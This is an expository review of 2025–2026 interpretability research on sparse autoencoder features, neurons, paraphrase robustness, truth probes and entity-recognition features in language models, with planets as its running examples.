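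### Concepts that form curves

Nested dictionaries still represent each concept as a direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts are curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface that reflects hue and lightness. Ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually. The model therefore seems to use the positions in between, even though they correspond to no actual day.

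An SAE can represent a loop like this in two ways. Two numbers can locate any point on a circle, but an SAE needs at least three features to cover it because feature strengths can't be negative. With three evenly spaced features, each would be active on most days of the week at varying strengths, and none would represent a particular day. Alternatively, the SAE could use seven features, one for each day. Each feature would have a clear label, but the list of features wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

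Bhalla and colleagues find that real sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and cover others with several redundant features. In a test on artificial activations, made by adding together points from known shapes, an SAE with 512 features recovered the shapes best when about four features were active at once. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes had to share features, and when more were active, many overlapping features responded to each point.

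This could explain why few features recur when researchers retrain an SAE, because a curve can be cut up in many equally good ways and each training run may find a different one. It could also explain why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since a push along one straight direction soon leaves the curve.

Planets have an order, from Mercury out to Neptune, and they vary in size and temperature. If a model arranges them along such a scale, an SAE might produce one feature for the small inner planets and another for the outer giants. Both could be labelled "planets", and each would have poor recall. Bhalla and colleagues, who didn't test planets, suggest looking for groups of features that tend to be active together, or that are rarely active together, and interpreting each group as a whole. They found known and new shapes this way, but they warn that features with mixed responses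 make the method unreliable.

### Sets of active features

If a concept is spread over several features, the full set of features active at a word might match human concepts better than any single feature does. Bolik and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They took 30,000 snippets of text and grouped those that activated similar sets of features. Many of the groups made sense, including one about political summits and conferences.

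The next test used data from psychologists who asked people in the 1970s how typical various things were of their categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features were active at that word in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. They measured the similarity of two words by how much their sets of active features overlapped, as Lindsey and colleagues did for translations. Then they clustered the words and compared the clusters with the human categories.

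The sets recovered the categories no better than the raw activations did. Within a category, they hardly helped. Ranking birds by their overlap with "bird" gave an order almost unrelated to the human ranking. The overlaps matched the model's similarities more closely than they matched human judgements.

The typicality result is limited evidence about SAEs, because raw activations also do badly on typicality and the measure ignores strength, so a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. The category result supports the third view better. Raw activations for birds are close enough together for a simple clustering method to find the group without needing a unit for "bird". Similarly, a model's activations could place Jupiter near Mars and far from a quasar even if its dictionary had no planet feature.

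Bolik and colleagues then tried adding adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect "yellow" to add some features at the noun and leave the existing ones active. They wrote 200 series of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, and measured the share of the noun's features that disappeared:

loss = (features active on the bare noun but not after the adjectives) / (features active on the bare noun)

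If "shovel" alone activated 50 features and 20 of them were inactive in "yellow shovel", the loss would be 40 percent. In the experiment, the loss was typically 20 to 60 percent and grew as the phrases got longer. Models of up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern.

Some of this loss is expected. Changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" moves the noun one token later and puts an adjective directly before it instead of "a". Features for grammar or position should therefore change, and the measure counts them along with features for meaning. Labels for the lost features scored slightly lower than labels for those that remained, which Bolik and colleagues treat as weak evidence that the lost features are harder to describe.

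They also applied the same SAE to earlier layers to check whether the lost features had been active there. About 60 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been, usually at the noun itself. At the layer where these features disappeared, the encoder's value for about 80 percent of them was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so that part of the activation had faded and the adjective hadn't pushed it in the opposite direction. The model may have already used the information, or moved it into a form that the SAE doesn't recognise.

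Absorption could explain some of the loss if a feature for yellow tools, say, took over from a feature for shovels. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are supposed to reduce absorption, showed much the same trends as the others. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that accidental overlap between directions could account for so much loss. In an artificial setting with known features, wide enough SAEs did keep the old features and add the new ones, so the method can work in principle. (SAEs with a fixed number of active features can't pass the test at all, because every newcomer has to displace something.)

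A feature that is active on "a planet" may be inactive on "a small, cold, rocky planet", and measuring recall only on bare nouns would miss this.

### Does meaning lie in the parts or in the whole?

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before language models existed. Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to many other words in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains why language models seem to fit this view. The numbers in a word's vector have no obvious meaning by themselves, but words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. "Jupiter" would then get its meaning from being close to "Saturn" and "orbit" and far from "teaspoon".

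The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no respectable account of what makes two meanings similar. Distance between vectors doesn't answer the objection by itself, because two words can be close in one model and far apart in another, with no standard for deciding which model is right. In earlier work, Grindrod and coauthors replied that two models capture a word's meaning alike to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, whatever the vectors themselves are. If the nearest neighbours of "Jupiter" are "Saturn", "Neptune" and "moons" in both GPT-2 and Llama, it doesn't matter that GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token and Llama uses 4,096.

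SAE features are a problem for holism because they suggest that word meanings are made of parts. "King" might be a combination of features for royalty, masculinity and leadership, each with a meaning of its own, and its neighbours would just be words that share some of those features. Grindrod argues that holism is still tenable as long as the features are countable.

Holists can also argue from absorption that nobody can work out what the planet feature stands for by considering it alone, because what it responds to depends on whether the dictionary also has a Jupiter feature. A defender of single features could reply that this dependence comes from the SAE's training and isn't evidence about the model.

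Holism is a claim about what gives a unit its meaning. It is separate from the view that concepts are spread over many units, which is about where the model stores information. A single neuron could hold all of a model's information about planets and still represent planets only because of the many other units that activate it and that it affects.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because they are part of the model itself, so which of them respond to Jupiter doesn't depend on how a second network was trained. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups went back to them with better tools.

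Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that they could explain a model's behaviour with no more neurons than SAE features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In a task where the model had to name the capital of a given city's state, small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state.

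Facts are a harder case, since they seem to involve many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied them through what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so they could use the J-lens to translate that vector into a list of words. To check these readings, they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

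Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. To see why, suppose that the model has to name the largest planet, that ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "Jupiter", and that "Saturn" has a score of 2. "Jupiter" leads by 5 to 2. Switching off any five of the neurons leaves it ahead, and "Saturn" wins only after seven are off. No single neuron contains the fact, so a researcher who switched them off one at a time would never see the answer change.

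Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represented things related to it. For the largest planet, these might be neurons for gas giants, great size and the name "Jupiter". The fact would be spread over several neurons but still readable. This is a milder version of the third view than one in which individual neurons make no sense by themselves.

One of their examples is a neuron at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John". It contributes when the model names John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and also when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John". Those texts seem to be an unrelated mix of computing and scripture, but the neuron's output is consistent. It supplies a name, so it is closer to a word feature than to a concept of either John. The link between the name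 and the tool or the evangelist must come from whatever activates the neuron in each case. A neuron that added "Mercury" for the innermost planet, the liquid metal and the messenger god would work the same way.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons they chose from descriptions and J-lens readings were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same were true for planets, a well-chosen planet neuron would detect some mentions that a search for names misses, and a trained probe would detect more.

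### One main job per neuron

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make the strongest claims for neurons. Neurons in recent models can have positive or negative activations, so each has two "poles", one for each sign. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. By comparison, OpenAI's neuron-labelling project in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

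Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs because the tool had processed only the text before each activation, but the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons developing new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether a unit follows words or concepts may therefore change as the model learns. This neuron ended up linking two forms of the same phrase, but it could still be responding to two spellings rather than their shared meaning. Testing it on a sentence about someone building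 their own shelves, with neither phrase in it, would help to decide.

The same essay reports a similar pattern in image models. Smaller networks have one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while larger ones have several neurons for particular kinds. This resembles feature splitting, except that it happens in the model itself. A large language model might therefore have neurons for individual planets where a small one has a neuron for planets in general. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), however, found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Both results can be right, since Cammarata blames the unreadable neurons of early image models on their design, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became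 readable once later improvements were added to one such model.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group of activations, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

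AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the descriptions were tested in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test for a "planets" neuron, because the description "astronomy" would probably pass it too. A stricter test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

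### How many neurons, and on which texts

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a concept could still be spread over many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted to the forum LessWrong in November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

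The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, their rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. These results are about how many neurons a model needs, not how many jobs each one has, so they don't contradict the 90 percent estimate. But they make it less likely that anyone could find out what a large model stores about planets by examining a handful of neurons.

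Another objection is that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts and documents used to get them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues this on the grounds that an explanation of a neuron should predict what happens in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on tokens known to cause strange behaviour. It reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that neurons would look worse on such texts.

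Even with ordinary text, a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the articles used to test it. A neuron that responds to the name "Mercury" would seem to represent only the planet if it were tested on encyclopedia articles about the solar system. If articles about thermometers and Roman religion were added, it would seem to represent the planet, the metal and the god.

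## Whether a feature survives rewording and separates two meanings of one word

A concept feature for Saturn should stay active when a text calls the planet "the ringed giant" but not when "Saturn" means a car.

A feature can easily pass the rewording test or the ambiguous-word test alone. A feature that is active at every token survives any rewording, and a feature that is active only on one exact sentence about the planet Saturn will never respond to a Saturn car. A word feature fails both tests, but a topic feature can pass both. Distinguishing a feature for astronomy from a feature for a planet therefore also requires sentences about astronomy that don't mention planets, as in the planet test for GPT-2 and Llama features.

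### One word with two meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a benchmark from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. One different-meaning pair for "space" has a sentence about astronauts in outer space and a sentence about the space between someone's teeth. A same-meaning pair has the sentence about teeth and one about an open space in the jungle. Every shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so the model can distinguish its meanings only from context.

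For each sentence, the researchers found the SAE feature that was most active at the shared word. They then checked whether both sentences in the pair had the same strongest feature, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Same meaning (556 pairs) | Different meanings (556 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest features | False negative | True negative |

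Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different ones. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature in which the meaning is also the same. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These scores can mislead. If an SAE had a feature for every spelling and that feature was always the strongest, its recall would be perfect, its precision 50 percent and its specificity zero, for an F1 of 0.67. An SAE whose strongest feature was random would have a specificity close to 100 percent and a recall close to zero. Minegishi and colleagues warn about the random case and recommend accuracy or F1 over specificity alone, but F1 gives a fairly good score to an SAE that never separates two meanings. Accuracy, the share of all pairs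 classified correctly, would be about 50 percent for both SAEs, so it is the safer summary.

Specificity improved from about layer 6 of 12 onward, even though SAEs reconstructed the deeper layers less accurately. A planet feature at layer 1 is therefore unlikely to separate Mercury the planet from the god and the metal. At layer 4, SAEs trained on the attention output had much higher specificity than SAEs trained on the MLP output or the residual stream, but a lower F1. Attention brings in the surrounding words, which differ between any two sentences. Some of the attention features may have responded to those words instead of the meaning, which would raise specificity and lower recall.

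Better reconstruction did not guarantee a better score. Two newer designs are meant to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features, and a JumpReLU SAE activates a feature only above a threshold. Both had lower F1 scores than the standard ReLU design, and TopK had the lowest. Larger dictionaries, which also improve reconstruction, did raise accuracy on the benchmark, until the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The ranking of designs is weak evidence about how well they handle ambiguous words, because features that track spelling can raise an SAE's F1.

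The benchmark also has the weakness of comparing only the strongest features. Minegishi and colleagues list the output words that some of these features make more likely. For "ball" meaning a dance, these include "oons", "istics" and "park", which would complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to track the spelling. For a ball used in sport, the strongest feature makes "handler" and "player" more likely. The benchmark counts this pair as a success because the two features differ, although neither seems to represent a dance. It could also miss a concept feature that is slightly less active than a word feature, since both kinds can be active at one token, as they were at "Bridge" in Claude 3 Sonnet.

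These results all come from GPT-2 small, and by default the researchers trained their SAEs on sentences from the dataset the benchmark is based on. Public SAEs for larger models could therefore score quite differently.

### A familiar word in unfamiliar tokens

Splitting a word into different tokens is a milder change than rewording, because the letters stay the same. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, took 500 words that are single tokens in five open models and split each into two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". If a model represents the concept of an airport, both forms should produce much the same representation.

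The researchers put the split word into a prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. They recorded the model's activations during the statement and subtracted the typical activations at those positions. Since the statement never changes, the remainder must come from the word before it. They then compared this remainder with the J-lens directions of all 500 whole words.

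The closest direction belonged to the original word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. The first fragment alone gave the right word at most 58.2 percent of the time, and the average of the two fragments at most 66.8 percent. So the models combine "air" and "port" into a representation very close to the one they have for "airport".

The split word still has the same letters as the whole one, so the experiment doesn't show that the representation is independent of spelling. It also can't separate two senses of a word, because each J-lens direction belongs to a token. The experiment didn't involve SAEs, so an SAE feature could still miss a planet's name that is split into several tokens.

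Another of their experiments is closer to "the ringed giant", because its prompts describe a thing without naming it. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to identify a black hole to reach it. The J-lens lists only single tokens, and it ranked "black" eighth. Gong and colleagues extended it by having the model complete fragments like "black" into candidate names, deriving a direction for each name and comparing these directions with the activation. "Black hole" scored highest.

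The researchers tried this on 2,400 prompts. Depending on the model and the type of lens, the right name reached the top ten in at least one middle layer for 23.1 to 61.9 percent of the prompts. When they added the right name to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2 and 98.8 percent. So the activations usually matched the thing described, and the main difficulty was including its name among the candidates.

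### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Converting a text changes every token but not its language, wording or meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, ran 30 sentences in both alphabets through Google's Gemma 3 models and compared the sets of SAE features active at the last token. On the measure that Lindsey and colleagues used for translations, the overlap was 0.58 between two versions of the same sentence and 0.28 between unrelated sentences in the two alphabets.

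Larger models separated the two cases better. Between the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, and the largest, with 27 billion, the overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model rewrote each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. The table gives the average overlap across all layers of the largest Gemma 3 model. Its last column shows roughly how many features two texts would share if each activated 15 features, a number within the usual range for these SAEs.

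| What differs between the two texts | Overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian) | 0.73 | 13 |
| Wording (English) | 0.63 | 12 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 10 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 | 8 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and Russian) | 0.13 | 3 |

About half of the features active on an English sentence were also active on a Russian paraphrase that shared only its meaning. Some of these features could respond only to the topic, because the comparison sentences were on unrelated subjects. Earlier work on multilingual features has the same weakness. The method also misses any feature that was active on a name early in the sentence but inactive by the end.

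Spelling, rather than meaning, might explain the overlap between alphabets. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) discusses "latent romanization", in which a model represents words from other scripts in Latin letters in its intermediate layers. If Gemma does this with Cyrillic, the two Serbian versions could share features for spelling. That would hardly explain the overlap between English and Russian, whose words mostly differ even when written in the same alphabet.

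Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and looked for features that were active mainly on one language. The features for a language in its own script typically had an overlap below 0.3 with the features for the same language in Latin letters, and the SAE features stayed far apart at every layer.

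But Verma and colleagues selected features that mark a language, while Karne counted every active feature, including those for content. A feature for Hindi text can depend on the script even if a feature for planets doesn't. The texts also differ, since models are trained on Serbian in both alphabets but, as Karne points out, rarely on romanized text.

### How often a single feature drops out

Overlap describes whole sets of features, so it can't show whether a feature labelled "planets" is among those that survive. Karne therefore also tested individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content. Depending on the layer, these features were inactive on 7 to 15 percent of the English paraphrases and 21 to 30 percent of the Serbian versions. They had all already survived one change of language, alphabet and wording, so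 a typical feature would probably do worse.

The alphabet mattered more in deeper layers. At layer 53 of 62, the features missed 25.6 percent of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6 percent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests features are less reliable on forms that are rare in training text. Serbian makes up less than 0.3 percent of web pages, and most of that text is in Latin letters. In some cases a more general feature may have been active instead, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean the model lost the content.

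Even within English, how often a feature survives rewording depends on the SAE's design. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For features active at least half of the time, the rate was 99.8 percent in a small SAE and 95.6 percent in a larger one that also kept more features active. For features active 0.5 to 5 percent of the time, the rates were 65.0 and 58.5 percent, respectively.

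To find the cause, the researchers varied the size of the dictionary and the number of features kept, k, separately. Dictionary size made little difference. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of the less common features from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, even though reconstruction improved. Minegishi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with ambiguous words: TopK SAEs with a smaller k had higher recall.

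The cutoff explains much of this. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 9, 7, 4.1 and 4.0. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the fourth feature replaces the third, although the scores have barely changed. At higher values of k, scores on either side of the cutoff tend to be closer together. Huang and colleagues found that features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it. They then trained SAEs to keep a text's active features ranked above the closest inactive ones on its paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of the less common features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

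The planet features in GPT-2 small are much rarer than any of these. Huang and colleagues left features below 0.5 percent out of their averages because those features had too few cases. Dictionary size may also matter more at larger scales. Tian and colleagues tested SAEs with up to a million features and found that features in larger dictionaries were, on average, less likely to respond to new texts resembling their examples.

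Replacing one word with a synonym can change which features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Across five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, 66 to 73 percent of the active features stayed the same on average. This loss is within the range Bolik and colleagues found when they added adjectives to a noun, although a synonym is supposed to keep the meaning the same.

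However, none of the individual features that Li and colleagues selected switched on or off. They had picked the features with the highest and lowest activation on the original text, so the changes were probably among features in between. A planet feature that is strongly active on a sentence should therefore stay active when a word is replaced with a synonym more often than one that is barely active. They also found that replacing a single token can change many active features while barely changing the model's own activations.

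Features that recur when researchers retrain an SAE may be more likely to survive a paraphrase. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, labels for non-recurring features often describe letters, capitals, prefixes or punctuation, while labels for recurring features more often describe how words function in context. This comparison relies on labels, so the connection still needs to be tested on paraphrases.

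### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

Rewording can also affect what a probe reads from a model's activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including simple claims about cities and animals. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Before rewording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the simple claims. Across all four datasets, some of them harder, one type of probe scored between 0.75 and 0.98 before rewording.

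The researchers then added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Rings, Saturn has"), or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity contained rarer sequences of words.

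When typos, punctuation changes and altered word order were introduced, the probes' AUC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. It fell in all four model families and on all four datasets, but by very different amounts. The AUC hardly fell for Gemma 3 4B and fell most for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Probes were no more robust on questions that a model answered correctly than on the rest.

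Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the statements. A probe trained on clean text could fail on typos even if the activations still separated true from false along a different direction. A new probe should find that direction, so the decline suggests that true and false statements had become harder to tell apart from the activations, at least at the last token of each statement, where the researchers looked.

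Translation lowered the AUC more than the other changes did, without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. The drop is surprising because so many features survive translation. A model may find it easier to recognise Saturn in French than to connect it with what the statement claims. By contrast, negating the statements changed neither their perplexity nor the AUC of one type of probe.

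Some of the changes may have damaged the content as well as the wording. A typo in "Saturn" could prevent the model from identifying the planet, even though it might still encode the fact. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were artificial and that natural paraphrases would be better, though hard to produce reliably. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can evaluate a claim about "the ringed giant" as well as the same claim about Saturn.

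### Directions trained to ignore rewording

A training objective can favour meaning over wording, though an ordinary SAE's doesn't. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) trained sets of directions on 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group contains an original sentence, about 24 rewordings (such as formal, casual and passive versions) and about 21 versions with a different meaning (such as a changed entity, quantity or time).

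Call the change in the activation Δm when the meaning changes and Δw when only the wording does. In simplified form, the loss is

L = ‖Δm − Aα‖² + β‖AᵀΔw‖² + γ‖AᵀA − I‖²

The columns of A are 256 directions, and α lists their strengths, at most 32 of which can be nonzero. The directions have to reconstruct changes in meaning to lower the loss. β weights the penalty for responding to changes in wording, and γ weights the penalty for directions that duplicate one another.

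The researchers compared how strongly the directions responded to changes in meaning and to changes in wording. Across seven models, the ratio of the meaning response to the wording response ranged from 1.05 to 2.05. When they trained the directions for reconstruction alone, the ratio ranged from 0.58 to 1.02, and in six of the seven models the directions responded more to wording than to meaning. In Mistral 7B, the ratio was 0.69 with reconstruction alone and 1.27 with the full training. The reconstruction-only version resembles an SAE but works on changes in activations, so it is only an approximate guide to what standard SAEs do.

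The directions also worked on some material outside the training data. When the researchers held out two of the eight styles of rewording, such as questions and passives, the ratio for those styles stayed above 1 in every model. On new groups of sentences, it ranged from 0.96 to 1.76.

A retrieval test shows more clearly how much this helps. Given a reworded sentence, the method searched for the original among 1,400 candidates. It ranked the right one first in 29 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the model, so most reworded sentences were still closer to a wrong original. An equal number of directions chosen by principal component analysis, which finds where the activations vary most, ranked the right one first in 20 to 29 percent of cases.

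Ahtesham and Zhong also checked whether the directions affect the model's predictions. They took a sentence with a changed meaning and removed its active directions from the activation. By their measure, this typically moved the prediction 7 to 29 percent of the way back to the original sentence's prediction, while removing inactive directions of the same strength had almost no effect. Depending on the model, only 24 to 47 percent of the directions had a very close match in another training run, even though all runs started from the same directions.

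A direction could do well in this training by tracking the spelling "Saturn" without representing the planet. Replacing "Saturn" with "Jupiter" counts as a change of meaning, but a formal or passive version of the sentence will usually keep the name. A direction for the spelling would therefore respond to the replacement and not to most of the rewordings. Preventing this would require rewordings that leave out the name and pairs of sentences in which "Saturn" is a planet in one and a car in the other.

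## Whether a feature carries knowledge that the model uses

Tests with rewordings and ambiguous words can show that a feature marks Jupiter as the subject of a text. But a feature could pass all of these tests without carrying anything the model has learned about Jupiter, such as the name of its largest moon. The tests also don't show whether the model uses the feature when it answers a question about Jupiter.

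A feature that responds to Jupiter may only mark where a text discusses the planet, as an index entry does, and carry no facts about it. A feature may also carry a fact, such as the planet's mass, that the model doesn't use when it answers a question. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature during a run and see which answers change.

### An active feature asserts nothing

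In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the concepts in an AI system from its propositions. "Jupiter" and "rings" are concepts, while "Jupiter has rings" is a proposition, which can be true or false. A system could believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or give it some probability. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

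A planet feature has the same limitation. It could be active on "Jupiter is a planet", "Jupiter is not a planet" and "Is Jupiter a planet?" A separate feature for negation might pick out the sentence with "not". But "Saturn is larger than Mars" and "Mars is larger than Saturn" contain the same words, and a list of active features would distinguish them only if it indicated which planet was larger.

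Chalmers allows that some features may stand for whole propositions, such as the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe. But a dictionary couldn't have a feature for every proposition. With 1,000 things and 100 possible relations between any two of them, there are about 100 million possible statements, roughly three times the number of features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Models must therefore build most propositions from parts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on how they might do this. When a model processes a statement that Greg lives in Italy, its vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in one part of activation space, and probes can use the match to identify who lives where. Chalmers suggests combining such probes with SAE features, but thinks much work remains.

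A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. According to Chalmers, such standing beliefs in a neural network would be in the weights, and only those in use at a given moment would be in the activations. SAE features describe activations. When a Jupiter feature is active, most of what the model has learned about Jupiter is still in the weights of other layers, and the feature may only help determine which facts the model retrieves.

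### Features for known and unknown names

Some features seem to track whether the model can recall anything about a thing at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in two Gemma 2 models, using names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They asked the model for facts about each one, such as who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers discarded the rest. For each SAE feature, they then computed a score from its activity at the last token of the name:

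separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature active on 90 percent of known names and 10 percent of unknown ones would score 0.8. The researchers wanted general features, so they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of name. A feature for famous basketball players would score well on players but badly on songs, so it would rank low. They ran the same search in reverse to find features active on unknown names. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

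The best feature for known names is active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best feature for unknown names is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and features for known names less often.

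Ferrando and colleagues then used these features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, whatever the type of entity. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The model normally gave LeBron James's birthplace correctly as Akron, Ohio, but it declined to answer when they strengthened the unknown-name feature.

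The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the experiment shows what the feature can do under very strong steering. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the SAE had learned these features from the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline questions it can't answer. That later training seems to have made use of features the base model already had.

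The unknown-name feature probably acts through attention. Some attention heads in later layers collect facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token less when the name is unknown. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less even to known names. The feature could therefore contain no facts about LeBron James and still control whether the model retrieves them.

### Knowledge or familiarity

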